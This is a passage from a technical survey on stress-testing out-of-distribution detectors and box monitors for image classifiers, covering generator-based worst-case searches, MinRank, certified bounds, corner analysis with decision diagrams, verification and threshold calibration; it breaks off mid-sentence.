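Pixel changes of this kind are unlikely to occur by themselves. No camera adds exactly the right 3,072 small errors. Yoon and colleagues therefore search among changes that people would recognise as ordinary variation, in a method they call Evaluation via Generation. A generator $g$ turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image, and the search looks for the $z$ whose image gets the lowest detector score:

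$$z^* = \arg\min_z\, s(g(z)).$$

They use three such generators, which they call variation models.

The affine model can rotate an existing OOD image by up to 45 degrees either way, shift it by up to 10 pixels in each direction, rescale it by a factor between 0.9 and 1.5, and slant it. The colour model changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Each model has only four or five settings to search, compared with 3,072 pixel values.

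The third model is StyleGAN2, a neural network that learns to produce new images resembling its training images. Yoon and colleagues trained one on house numbers from SVHN and another on celebrity faces from CelebA. Each turns a list of 64 numbers into an image, so the search can find a picture of a house number that isn't in SVHN.

Finding the lowest score is difficult because the score rises and falls many times as $z$ changes. A local search, which only accepts improvements, stops in the first valley it reaches. Yoon and colleagues instead draw samples from a distribution that favours low scores:

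$$p(z) \propto e^{-s(g(z))/T}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the sampler favours low-scoring images. Nearly all the probability is at the lowest score when $T$ is near zero, while the sampler moves almost at random when $T$ is large. Yoon and colleagues rescale each detector's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary images and set $T = 1$, so an image that scores 2 lower than another is about seven times as probable.

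The sampling uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Each chain starts at a random $z$ and proposes a small random step. The chain takes the step if the new image scores lower, and takes it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$ if the new image scores higher by $\Delta$. At $T = 1$, the chain accepts a rise of 1 about 37% of the time, which lets it leave a local minimum, but it almost never accepts a rise of 5. The tester keeps the lowest-scoring image that the chain visited. In a comparison on house numbers under affine changes, this method found lower scores than a local search that adjusts one setting at a time.

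The algorithm needs only the detector's scores, not its gradients, so it works on any detector with a graded score. If a monitor only accepts or rejects, its output doesn't show whether a small change brings a rejected input closer to acceptance, so the search has nothing to guide it. Finding the corners of a box monitor where it accepts inputs despite having no training examples there therefore requires other methods.

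A chain would eventually visit every valley if it ran forever, but in practice it runs for a limited number of steps and may not reach them all. Any missed input the search finds is real, but finding none is only weak evidence that none exist. The measured AUROC is therefore an optimistic estimate of the true worst case.

### How far the scores fall

Yoon and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN and CelebA as the OOD data. For each combination of detector and variation model, they ran 5,000 chains of 2,000 steps and compared the 5,000 images they kept with 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Each combination requires ten million detector scores. At the speeds they report for a single graphics card, scoring would take half an hour for a plain softmax detector and about three days for CSI, the slowest.

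The researchers first tested the search on three detectors whose weakness they already knew, including the generative model Glow, which gives simple images high likelihoods. As expected, the search found blurry images with large areas of a single colour, which was evidence that it works.

The other detectors all had an AUROC above 0.9 on ordinary SVHN images. The paper's text gives the number of detectors as 13, ten of them strong, but its results table lists 14, eleven of them strong. The ranks below are among those eleven. CSI combines several scores computed from features that a network learned without class labels. OE is Outlier Exposure, scored by maximum softmax probability, and MD is a Mahalanobis detector that uses several layers. GOOD is Bitterwolf and colleagues' own method, which trains a classifier to have provably low confidence around outliers.

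| Detector | AUROC, ordinary SVHN | AUROC, generator search |
|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 (1st) | 0.893 (1st) |
| OE | 0.997 (joint 2nd) | 0.620 (3rd) |
| MD | 0.993 (6th) | 0.169 (10th) |
| GOOD | 0.943 (10th) | 0.515 (5th) |

MD's fall is surprising because Yoon and colleagues had tuned its layer weights on 1,000 house-number images from SVHN. The search still found new house-number images that MD scored as more normal than most CIFAR-10 images. An autoencoder-based detector called NAE did even worse, falling from 0.935 to 0.005.

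GOOD rises five places and MD drops four, but the rest of the order hardly changes, and the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.8 across all eleven detectors. The gaps between scores change far more. The top four detectors on the ordinary test were within 0.002 of one another, which would normally count as a tie, but under the generator search they range from 0.616 to 0.893.

CSI doesn't keep its lead on faces. When the generator search starts from CelebA, CSI's AUROC falls from 0.890 to 0.484, which ranks seventh of the eleven detectors. ATOM, a classifier trained on hard-to-detect outliers, ranks first with 0.771. A search explores inputs near whatever OOD data the tester starts from, so its results depend on the choice of test set, as an ordinary benchmark's do. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge this and add that even a perfect result wouldn't guarantee that a detector catches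 every possible outlier.

The images a search finds can be more useful than the scores, because they can show what kinds of input a detector misses. MD tended to accept pictures that were mostly pink or cyan, and its AUROC fell to 0.484 on house numbers when the search could change only their colours. SSD, another detector that uses features learned without labels, repeatedly accepted faces of blonde white women. An engineer can act on these patterns, for instance by adding pink images to the tests.

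StyleGAN2 produces convincing house numbers from random codes, but the search sometimes reached codes that produced noise. Yoon and colleagues kept these images because noise is clearly OOD, but they don't say how many of the misses were noise. Noise is a fair test of a detector, but including it weakens the claim that the generator search measures robustness to natural variation.

### The single worst image

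The AUROC under search still averages over 5,000 images. Yoon and colleagues also report MinRank, which depends only on the worst one. It is the number of ID test images that score lower than the most normal-looking OOD image:

$$\mathrm{MinRank} = \#\{\,i : s(x_i) < \min_j s(o_j)\,\},$$

where the $x_i$ are the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the $o_j$ are the OOD images. A perfect detector gets 10,000. A MinRank of 0 means that some house number looks more normal to the detector than every CIFAR-10 image.

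A detector's MinRank determines how many false alarms it must raise to catch every OOD image in a set. The threshold must lie below the lowest OOD score, so the detector also flags every in-distribution image that scores above it. On ordinary SVHN images, OE has an AUROC of 0.997 but a MinRank of 5,636, so catching them all would mean flagging 44% of CIFAR-10 images. After the generator search, its MinRank is 1,774 and the share of CIFAR-10 images flagged rises to 82%. For CSI, the share rises from 18% to 31%.

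GOOD's MinRank falls only from 2,141 to 1,609, even though its AUROC nearly halves. Its worst ordinary house-number image was already almost as bad as anything the search could find. CEDA, a classifier trained on outliers much as OE is, has a better MinRank than GOOD before the search, 3,348, but falls to 0.

In the generator results, all the chains explore the same set of images, so with enough steps they would all end at the same lowest score. The AUROC would then equal MinRank divided by 10,000, which for OE is at most 0.18, rather than the reported 0.62. The reported AUROC therefore partly measures how hard the misses are to find in 2,000 steps, and a longer search would lower it.

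MinRank depends more on luck than on the number of steps, because a single strange image can determine it. For a detector called ROWL, the five runs gave an average MinRank of 260 with a standard error of 179.

### Which failures carry over

Yoon and colleagues also gave each detector the images that had fooled the others. NAE and MD missed many of them. Detectors of similar design tended to miss the same images. This was true of GOOD, OE and CEDA, which all use a classifier's confidence, and of SSD and CSI, which both learn features without labels. OE and CSI, whose designs differ, each caught the images that had fooled the other.

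An attacker might therefore not need access to the monitor, since images found by searching against a similar detector could also fool the real one. The transfer results also suggest running two dissimilar detectors and flagging an input if either one detects it as out-of-distribution. But the images in those results came from searches against one detector at a time. A search against the pair would look for images that both miss, and we can't tell from the transfer results how many of those exist.

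Robustness to small pixel changes carried over poorly to rotation and shifting. ACET uses the same training as CEDA, except that it lowers the classifier's confidence on the worst pixel change it can find around each outlier, not just on the outlier itself. The table compares ACET and CEDA with OE and GOOD on SVHN.

| Detector | Ordinary | Pixel search | Affine search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 |
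| CEDA | 0.987 | 0.690 | 0.636 |
| ACET | 0.966 | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| GOOD | 0.943 | 0.714 | 0.565 |

OE has no protection against pixel changes and does worst against them, but it does about as well as ACET against affine changes and clearly better than GOOD. This is probably because affine changes can alter pixel values much more than the pixel changes ACET and GOOD train against. Shifting a white digit on a black background by one pixel changes some values along its edge by almost 1, about a hundred times the $\epsilon$ of 0.01, so their small training neighbourhoods contain no shifted digits. CSI, whose training includes similar transformations, kept an AUROC of 0.940.

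Yoon and colleagues conclude that robustness to one kind of change doesn't necessarily bring robustness to another, though it can sometimes help. They list CEDA among the robustly trained detectors, but its training lacks the worst-case term that ACET's has, so comparing the two helps show the term's effect. Under affine changes, ACET scores higher than CEDA on house numbers (0.753 to 0.636) and on faces (0.593 to 0.343).

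The results in the pixel column also depend a lot on how the search is done. Yoon and colleagues searched without gradients on the published CEDA network from Bitterwolf and colleagues' project and got 0.690, whereas Bitterwolf and colleagues got 0.257 using gradients and the same $\epsilon$.

### Proving a limit on the worst case

If a better search can always lower the number, a tester would like to know how low it could go. Bitterwolf and colleagues compute a lower limit with interval bound propagation. They send a range for every pixel, from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$, through the network instead of a single image, and work out the range of every value in the next layer.

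Suppose a neuron computes $2a - 3b + 1$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The largest result uses the largest $a$ and the smallest $b$, which gives 1.9. The smallest result uses the opposite ends and gives 0.9. The ReLU function leaves this range unchanged, because both ends are positive, and the next layer repeats the calculation. At the last layer, this gives an upper bound $u_{kl}$ on how far the logit of class $k$ can exceed that of class $l$. The classifier's confidence anywhere in the neighbourhood is then at most

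$$\max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}}.$$

For the chimpanzee photograph, GOOD's confidence provably stays below 22.7% for every class, where 10% would be complete uncertainty.

The bound holds for every image in the neighbourhood, but it can be much too loose. Suppose two neurons both output $a$, which can vary over an interval of width 0.2, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer and make the bound useless in a network that wasn't trained to keep it small. GOOD therefore minimises the bound during training, on a large collection of outliers.

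A tester now has two numbers. The adversarial AUROC uses the highest confidence that a search found around each OOD image, and the guaranteed AUROC uses the upper bound. The true worst case lies between them:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{guaranteed}} \le \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{worst}} \le \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{adversarial}}.$$

With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, CIFAR-100 as the OOD set and $\epsilon = 0.01$, Bitterwolf and colleagues report these percentages:

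| Training | Ordinary | Adversarial | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| ACET | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| GOOD, bound applied to 80% of outliers | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD, bound applied to all outliers | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

The search covered 1,000 OOD images and the bound covered the whole test set, so the limits have a small sampling error. The first GOOD network's worst case is between about 42% and 48% and OE's is at most 11%, so GOOD is better in the worst case, and a stronger attack could not reverse that. ACET may well be the best of the four, but these numbers can't confirm it because its worst case could be anywhere from 0% to 74.5%.

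Bitterwolf and colleagues had good reason to distrust the adversarial column, because a failed attack can make a network look robust when it isn't. A network's output can be completely flat around an OOD image, so every gradient is zero and an attack that follows gradients gets stuck. To avoid overestimating the robustness of some methods, they had to restart the attacks several times and also use attacks transferred from other networks.

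The two GOOD rows show that the guarantee lowers ordinary AUROC. The training outliers included photographs of CIFAR-10 classes, so forcing low confidence around them also made the network less confident on ordinary images. Applying the bound only to the easiest 80% of outliers recovered much of the ordinary AUROC. Classification accuracy was only slightly lower than with OE, at 90.1% compared with 90.7%. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) claims guarantees of this kind with almost no loss in accuracy or ordinary detection for a later method, which also fixes the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the training data.

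A certificate covers only the range of input changes it was computed for. GOOD's guarantee applies to pixel changes of up to 0.01, and it had the lowest AUROC of the eleven strong detectors when the search included rotations and shifts of house-number images.

### Training on boundary examples

If a search can find inputs near the edge of what a detector accepts, similar inputs could be used to train it. In *BOOD*, Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) generate such images from the ID data alone. They train an image encoder whose features Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, can turn back into images. For every training image, they count how many small steps its feature vector must move before the classifier's prediction changes, and keep the 5% that need the fewest. They move those vectors across the decision boundary and two steps further, convert the results into 100,000 images, and train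 the network to distinguish these from the real ones.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, this reduced the average FPR95 over five OOD sets to 10.7%, from 40.3% for the best earlier method. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the average fell only from 38.8% to 35.4%, and results on one of the four OOD sets got slightly worse.

Selecting the closest features and pushing them across the boundary both matter. When Liao and colleagues chose the CIFAR-100 features at random and then pushed them, the FPR95 was 44.3%. When they used the closest features without pushing them, the FPR95 was 99.6% and the AUROC was 7.8%. The features used as outliers in that case came from ordinary images, so the network learned to flag the wrong inputs.

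Krumbiegel and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem in their two-dimensional examples, where artificial outliers generated with random step sizes overlapped the real data and blurred the detector's boundary. They suggest adjusting the step size during training to move the outliers closer to the data if the detector's average confidence on ordinary inputs stays above a chosen level, such as 0.95, and farther away otherwise.

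The boundary in BOOD separates known classes from each other and does not mark the edge of the training data. An unknown animal whose features fall in the middle of the cat class is far from that boundary. In *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li and Zhang (2025) argue that outliers sampled only near class boundaries vary too little. Like Yoon and colleagues, they use Markov chains, but for a different purpose. Each chain starts halfway between two classes and moves towards points farther from both, and the method rejects any points too close to the training data. The network then trains on outliers that range from subtle to obvious.

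*DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative model's mistakes as negative examples. A second network is trained to tell real image patches from the model's slightly blurred reconstructions and its invented patches. As the model's patches become more realistic, the second network has to draw a tighter boundary around the real ones. This network reached an AUROC of 95.5% at telling ImageNet photographs from corrupted versions of them, which is only desirable if the corrupted versions count as OOD.

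The main results for all three methods come from ordinary test sets. BOOD's 10.7% is an average over a collected set of images, and Liao and colleagues didn't search for images their detector still misses. Stoica and colleagues did attack recent detectors, but they changed only pixels and left variations made by generative models to future work.

### Are worst cases too rare to matter?

One objection is that a monitor in use receives typical inputs, not the worst ones. If a detector misses only pink house numbers tilted by 40 degrees, and nobody ever photographs one, the miss does no harm, and sacrificing ordinary performance to prevent it makes the monitor worse. GOOD's ordinary AUROC was about seven points lower than OE's, and most of its extra protection is against pixel changes that no camera produces.

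This argument is strong when nobody is trying to fool the monitor and a single miss does little harm. Its strength also depends on how many OOD inputs the monitor receives. Suppose one OOD input in 100,000 falls in a blind spot. A monitor that receives a thousand OOD inputs a year will probably never miss one for this reason. A fleet of cars that meets ten million will miss about a hundred, which is too many if each miss can cause a crash.

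The argument fails altogether when there is an attacker, because the attacker decides how often the worst case occurs. Karunanayake and colleagues give fraud detection, spam filters and malware detectors as examples. A fraudster who finds one kind of transaction that gets through will use it again.

The objection also assumes that natural inputs are easy, but some are hard. The images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark built from ImageNet's own validation set, defeat detectors without any search. Across 21 detectors and all the classifiers tested, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%. With the best detector chosen for each set, the classifier that did best on other OOD sets had an average FPR95 of 21.2% on those sets and 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Karunanayake and colleagues describe a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla's vision system mistook the white side of an ordinary trailer for bright sky.

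MinRank is the same whether a detector misses one image in a million or half of them. A tester can estimate how common the misses are by scoring random variations as well as searching for the worst ones. If 5,000 random rotations and shifts of house numbers produce no misses but the search produces many, the blind spot is probably small, and an engineer whose system faces no adversaries may reasonably leave it unfixed. If the detector misses a fifth of the random variations, the ordinary test set was too narrow to reveal a common failure.

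## How can symbolic methods find gaps in what a monitor accepts?

The searches described so far follow a graded score, so they help little with a monitor that only accepts or rejects. But if the accepted region has a simple shape, as it does for box monitors, a tester can work out directly which parts of it contain no training data.

### How a box monitor works

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) build a monitor from boxes, an idea they took from program analysis, where boxes describe the range of values that a program's variables can have. They run the training set through a trained network and record the feature vectors of the correctly classified examples at a layer near the output. They then cluster each class's vectors and draw the smallest box around each cluster, using the lowest and highest value of every feature. For a new input, the monitor accepts the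 network's predicted class if the feature vector lies in one of that class's boxes, and rejects it otherwise.

In a small example from the paper, four training inputs of one class have the feature vectors (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 in the first feature and from 0.45 to 0.51 in the second. The monitor would accept a new input at (0.45, 0.47) and reject one at (0.45, 0.60).

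The monitor stores only two numbers per feature for each box, however large the training set is, and checking a new input takes at most two comparisons per feature for each box. On a laptop, monitoring several layers took less than a millisecond per image.

A box can miss unfamiliar inputs because it checks each feature separately. Suppose a monitor uses one box around all its training signs, which are either red triangles or blue discs. One feature is high for red things and another is high for round things. Both features range from low to high in the training data, so the box also accepts a red balloon, which is high in both, and a grey wall, which is low in both.

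Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that an unfamiliar input can fall inside a box, and suggest running another kind of detector in parallel. They applied a softmax threshold to the inputs the boxes accepted, but found no combination that did better.

### A trillion corners

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, look for unseen combinations at the corners of the boxes. If feature $j$ ranges from $a_j$ to $b_j$, they mark off a narrow strip of width $\delta_j$ at each end. A corner consists of one strip for every feature:

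$$[a_j,\ a_j+\delta_j] \quad\text{or}\quad [b_j-\delta_j,\ b_j] \qquad \text{for each } j.$$

Each corner of a box takes either the lower or upper bound of every feature, so $k$ boxes in $d$ dimensions have $k \cdot 2^d$ corners. One box with 40 features has about 1.1 trillion corners.

A corner is supported if at least one training example has its feature vector there. If the strips don't overlap, each training example can support at most one corner of a box, so the 60,000 training images of MNIST can support at most 60,000 of the 1.1 trillion corners. Since nearly every corner is unsupported, a tester needs a way to choose which ones to examine. Cheng and colleagues give priority to corners far from all the training data.

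To measure distance, they turn each feature vector into a string of bits. With three bits per feature, the code depends on where the feature lies in its range:

| Position in the range | Code |
|---|---|
| Lower strip | 000 |
| Lower half of the middle | 001 |
| Upper half of the middle | 011 |
| Upper strip | 111 |

The codes of all the features, written one after another, make up the string. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ. With these codes, it also equals the number of steps between the two vectors, summed over the features. Using more bits per feature makes the steps smaller.

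Cheng and colleagues store the strings in a binary decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that tests one bit at a time and ends in either "in the set" or "not in the set". The diagram merges branches that continue identically, which can save a lot of space. A string represents a corner if each feature's three bits are all 0 or all 1. Checking one feature takes five nodes, one for the first bit and two on each of the branches that follow, before the branches merge. So 200 nodes can describe all 1.1 trillion corners of a box with 40 features.

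The algorithm builds one diagram $T$ for the strings of the training examples and another, $C$, for all the corners. Subtracting one set from the other gives the unsupported corners, $C \setminus T$. To remove those close to the training data, the algorithm enlarges $T$. It goes through the bit positions one at a time and adds a copy of every training string with that bit flipped, so that the set contains every string within one bit of a training example. After $\Delta$ rounds it contains every string within $\Delta$ bits. The result is

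$$(C \setminus T) \setminus T_{\le \Delta}.$$

All these steps operate on whole diagrams, so the computer never has to go through the corners one by one.

The paper illustrates this with a box that has two features and three bits for each. The four corners are 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111. Training examples lie in the first and the last, which leaves two unsupported corners:

| Unsupported corner | Closest training string | Bits that differ |
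|---|---|---|
| 111000 | 011000 | 1 |
| 000111 | 011111 | 2 |

With $\Delta = 1$, the algorithm flips the first bit of 011000, gets 111000 and drops that corner. It keeps 000111, where the first feature is low and the second is high.

If a monitor has several boxes, a corner of one box may lie inside another. Cheng and colleagues discard a corner if its outermost point is deep inside another box. This saves effort, but the monitor still accepts inputs in that corner, and the second box might have no training data there either.

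The diagram for the training set can be much larger than the one for the corners, because training data are less regular. Henzinger and colleagues tried an earlier monitor that stores the on-off patterns of neurons in a decision diagram. It worked on a layer of 40 neurons but ran out of memory at 8 GB on a layer of 84. But Cheng and colleagues' own experiments include a layer of 84 neurons, so such diagrams can sometimes handle that size.

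The distance filter removes few corners when $\Delta$ is small. With 40 features and $\Delta = 3$, a training example can rule out at most 80 corners. This maximum occurs with two bits per feature when exactly one feature is in the middle of its range, which puts two corners one bit away and 78 three bits away. All 60,000 MNIST images together rule out at most 4.8 million of the 1.1 trillion corners. A tester who chose the upper or lower strip for each feature by coin toss would almost always get a corner that passes the filter. The diagram is more useful at large distances, where few corners are left and coin tosses would miss them. It can also prove that no corner lies beyond a given distance.

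Gaps can also occur away from the corners. Krumbiegel and colleagues' training points, for example, lie along a ring, so a box around them has an empty middle. The monitor accepts inputs there, but the corner search doesn't cover that region. If each of 40 features can be low, medium or high, only about one combination in 11 million is a corner, where every feature is either low or high.

### High confidence without data

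Cheng and colleagues tested two classifiers, one for MNIST digits and one for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They monitored the layer just before the output, which has 40 neurons in the MNIST network and 84 in the GTSRB network. For each network, they took 1,000 unsupported corners and drew 10 random points from each corner. The points are already feature vectors, so the researchers could feed all 10,000 into the rest of the network to get class probabilities without needing images.

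On MNIST, samples from many of the corners got a high softmax probability, even though the corners were more than three bits from any training example. An input with these features would pass the box monitor, and a softmax threshold would probably not reject it either.

Cheng and colleagues then retrained the part of the network after the monitored layer. They trained it on the feature vectors of the ordinary training images, with their correct labels, and on the samples from the corners, with a target of 10% for every digit. This is much like outlier exposure, except that the outliers are feature vectors instead of images. The earlier layers had to stay fixed because changing them would alter the features and invalidate the boxes.

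After retraining, the average softmax value for the corner samples was about 0.1, as it should be for a network with no preference among ten digits. Accuracy hardly changed, from 99.34% to 99.24% on training images and from 98.8% to 98.84% on test images. The box monitor still accepts the same inputs, so the retraining only helps if something also checks the softmax probability.

Cheng and colleagues apparently measured the improvement on the same corners they had used for retraining. It can't extend to every corner of the box if only one linear layer follows the monitored features, as is usual. The difference between two logits is then a linear function of the features plus a constant, so its value at any point inside the box is a weighted average of its values at the corners. If the logits were equal at every corner, they would be equal throughout the box, and the network could no longer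 classify ordinary digits. The network would need at least one nonlinear layer after the monitored features to produce equal logits at every corner and different ones inside the box.

### Can any image reach a corner?

A corner may be empty because no image can produce its combination of features. Suppose one neuron computes $a$ and another computes $1-a$, and $a$ ranges from 0 to 1 in the training data. The box is then a square with four corners, but no input can make both neurons high or both low, so two of the corners are unreachable. If most of the 1.1 trillion corners are unreachable, their number is a poor measure of the risk.

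Cheng and colleagues tried to generate images for the corners in two ways. They first used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a neuron's activation back to the pixels that contributed to it, to find the part of an image that makes each neuron's value high or low. They hoped to assemble a new image from such parts, but the parts were not separable. On a 20 km/h sign, for instance, the area that contributed to a neuron's highest values overlapped considerably with the area that contributed to its lowest.

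They then started from a training image $x$ with label $y$ and changed its pixels step by step to reduce

$$-\lambda \cdot \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \lVert z(x) - p_c \rVert_2,$$

where $z(x)$ is the feature vector and $p_c$ is a point in the chosen corner. The first term favours a wrong prediction, the second favours features close to the corner, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. In one case, an altered image of a 1 landed in the corner and the network classified it as a 4. At least one corner is therefore reachable, and the monitor accepts an image there that the network gets wrong.

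When the strips were narrow, however, it was difficult to get an image into a particular corner with this method. Either no such image exists or the optimisation got stuck, and more attempts of the same kind wouldn't show which. Cheng and colleagues say that only formal verification could settle the question.

Unreachable corners, where no input can produce the features, matter more for estimating risk than for retraining. Training the network to be unsure there does no harm if accuracy stays the same, as it did on MNIST.

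### What a solver can prove

*Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual verification problem, in which a verifier takes a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. The verifier either returns an input for which both conditions hold or reports that none exists. In the paper's toy example, the verifier checks whether a small network can output 25 or more for non-negative inputs, and it returns the input (1, 3), which produces an output of 26.

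To apply this to a corner, a tester would cut the network off at the monitored layer. The input condition would require every pixel value to lie between 0 and 1, and the output condition would require each feature to lie in its strip. A sampling or gradient search might find an image that satisfies both, but only a verifier can show that no such image exists.

Amir and colleagues used verification to compare independently trained networks, not to test monitors. They wanted to keep the networks that agree with one another over a whole range of inputs, because they expected those networks to handle unfamiliar inputs best. For each pair, they used a verifier to check whether any input makes the outputs differ by at least $\alpha$. They raised $\alpha$ if such an input existed and lowered it if not, halving the remaining interval each time until they had the largest disagreement. A gradient search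 can miss the input with the largest disagreement and so make two networks look more alike than they are. They report that verification gave better results than gradient-based methods in tests that included balancing a pole on a cart and controlling internet congestion. A tester could use the same halving procedure to find how close any image can get to a corner.

The obstacle is computing time. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes branch and bound, a method many verifiers use, and a way to speed it up. The verifier first computes a rough bound on the output, much as Bitterwolf and colleagues do with intervals. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier picks one ReLU neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is negative and one where it isn't. The ReLU is linear in each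 case, so the bound usually gets tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has settled every case, and $K$ neurons can produce up to $2^K$ cases.

Ren and colleagues split on several neurons at once to skip cases that are unlikely to be provable yet. This reduced the average time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems with MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The speedup is useful but small compared with the growth in the number of cases, which can double with every neuron.

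Most work on verifying networks, according to Amir and colleagues, concerns small changes to a given image. The corner problem is harder because it allows every possible image, so the initial bounds are extremely loose. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, address this difficulty with a method called INVPROP. It starts from a set $S$ of outputs and computes a region that is certain to contain every input leading to $S$. To do so, it finds a lower limit, for several directions $c$, on the solution of

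$$\min_x\ c^\top x \quad \text{subject to } f(x) \in S.$$

Each limit gives a straight boundary, and none of these inputs lie beyond it. INVPROP also uses the output condition to tighten the bounds on earlier layers, and repeats this several times.

Kotha and colleagues tried INVPROP on a small OOD detector that takes points in a plane as input. The network has one logit for each of two known classes and a third for outliers, and the detector accepts a point if either class logit is larger than the outlier logit. The researchers enclosed the accepted region with boundaries in 40 directions.

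| Method | Enclosed area ÷ accepted area | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 1.47 | 1,562 s |
| INVPROP | 4.39 | 3.8 s |
| INVPROP, plane divided into four parts | 1.14 | 12 s |

The exact solver's outline is 47% too large because it is a single convex shape and the accepted region isn't convex. With one outline for each quarter of the plane, the total is only 14% too large. Within the bounded part of the plane that it covers, the calculation proves that the detector will reject every point outside the outline, which no collection of test points could prove.

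The same method would work for a corner, which can be written as two linear inequalities per feature. If INVPROP found that the remaining region was empty, no image could reach the corner. If the region wasn't empty, we still wouldn't know whether any image could, because the region might contain only images that come close.

It's unclear how well this would work for images. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values instead of two coordinates, and Kotha and colleagues warn that dividing up the input space might not scale to higher dimensions. They did apply INVPROP to an object detector with 167,000 neurons, but to test robustness around given images. Of 116 harder problems in that test, an existing verifier solved 48 within five minutes each, and with INVPROP added it solved six more.

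Developers of monitors tend to be pessimistic about verification. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024), in *Monitizer*, which presents a tool for tuning and comparing monitors, call verification essentially infeasible for practical networks. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes it as struggling to scale to production models. Both propose monitoring as the practical alternative. Their judgement seems right for a car's full vision system. But the MNIST network in the corner experiments is far smaller, and a verifier might well give a definite answer for individual corners there, though not for a trillion of them.

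*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) reduces the work of verification by checking a neural controller's safety during operation, over only a short period ahead instead of for every possible state. This suits systems whose next states can be predicted from the current one. A camera's next image is much harder to predict, so the method doesn't transfer easily to image monitors.

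Verification also needs a precise statement of what the monitor should do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, says that engineers must check proposed monitors against the properties they were derived from. An OOD detector has no such property, because nobody can write down a formula for "looks like a traffic sign". One possible substitute is "accept nothing far from every training example", which a box monitor violates in its unsupported corners.

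### Making the boxes tighter

Another approach shrinks the empty space. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, one group of training vectors fills a square from 0 to 1 in the first feature and from 2 to 3 in the second, and another group has the ranges swapped. A single box around both groups has an area of 9, while two separate boxes have a total area of 2. With more features, the reduction can be far greater.

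Small boxes cause false alarms if there are too few training examples to show how much ordinary inputs vary. Henzinger and colleagues had this problem with GTSRB, where each class had fewer than 1,000 training images, so they used fewer clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%. In a layer of 84 neurons, making every side 10% longer multiplies the volume of a box by about 3,000.

Other shapes can cut off the corners of a box. An octagon is a box with additional diagonal limits for each pair of features, so it can exclude inputs where two features are both high. Henzinger and colleagues tried octagons on one layer of an MNIST network. Boxes on four layers detected more unfamiliar inputs with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds where the octagons took 121. The boxes had the advantage of more layers, but the result suggests that requiring an input to fall inside a box at every layer can improve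 detection with little computation.

In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) cluster the training examples by which neurons are active and draw a box around each cluster. They use summaries of several convolutional layers as well as the features near the output. They also replace the yes-or-no decision with a score that counts the features outside their range in the best-fitting box of the predicted class.

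A box monitor with a graded score can be included in the usual rankings. Azeem and colleagues had to leave the original box monitor out of their AUROC comparison of 19 monitors because it has no single threshold to vary. But the new score is 0 everywhere inside a box, so an input in an unsupported corner gets the same score as a typical training example. Such inputs are less likely only because the boxes are smaller.

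Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, also count the features outside their range, but they set each range to about two standard deviations either side of the mean, which excludes the extreme values that would stretch an ordinary box. If the features are Gaussian, about 5% of each feature's ordinary values fall outside its range. With 40 independent features, only about 13% of ordinary inputs would have every feature in range, so the monitor has to accept inputs with some features out of range. It still ignores which combinations of high and low values occur together, so any input with every feature just inside its limit gets the best possible score.

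A Mahalanobis detector would easily reject that input. If the 40 features are independent and Gaussian with variance 1, an ordinary input scores 40 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9, while an input with every feature two standard deviations from its mean scores 160. Real features don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the calculation suggests that a distance-based detector would complement a box monitor better than the softmax threshold that Henzinger and colleagues tried. It still wouldn't reject inputs in the empty middle of the ring, which the box accepts and the Mahalanobis detector rates as the most typical.

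## How is the alarm threshold set, and what does it guarantee?

Even a detector with a high AUROC needs a threshold before it can run as a monitor. The simple method from the first section sets the threshold at the score in position $n(1-\alpha)$ among $n$ sorted ordinary scores. This works well with 10,000 scores. With 20 scores and $\alpha = 0.05$, however, the threshold is the 19th score, and a new ordinary input exceeds it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, almost twice the intended rate. Conformal calibration corrects for the small sample.

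### Conformal calibration

Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard version. The engineer trains the detector and then leaves it unchanged. The detector scores $n$ ID inputs that played no part in the training, which gives the calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. For a new input with score $s$, the monitor computes

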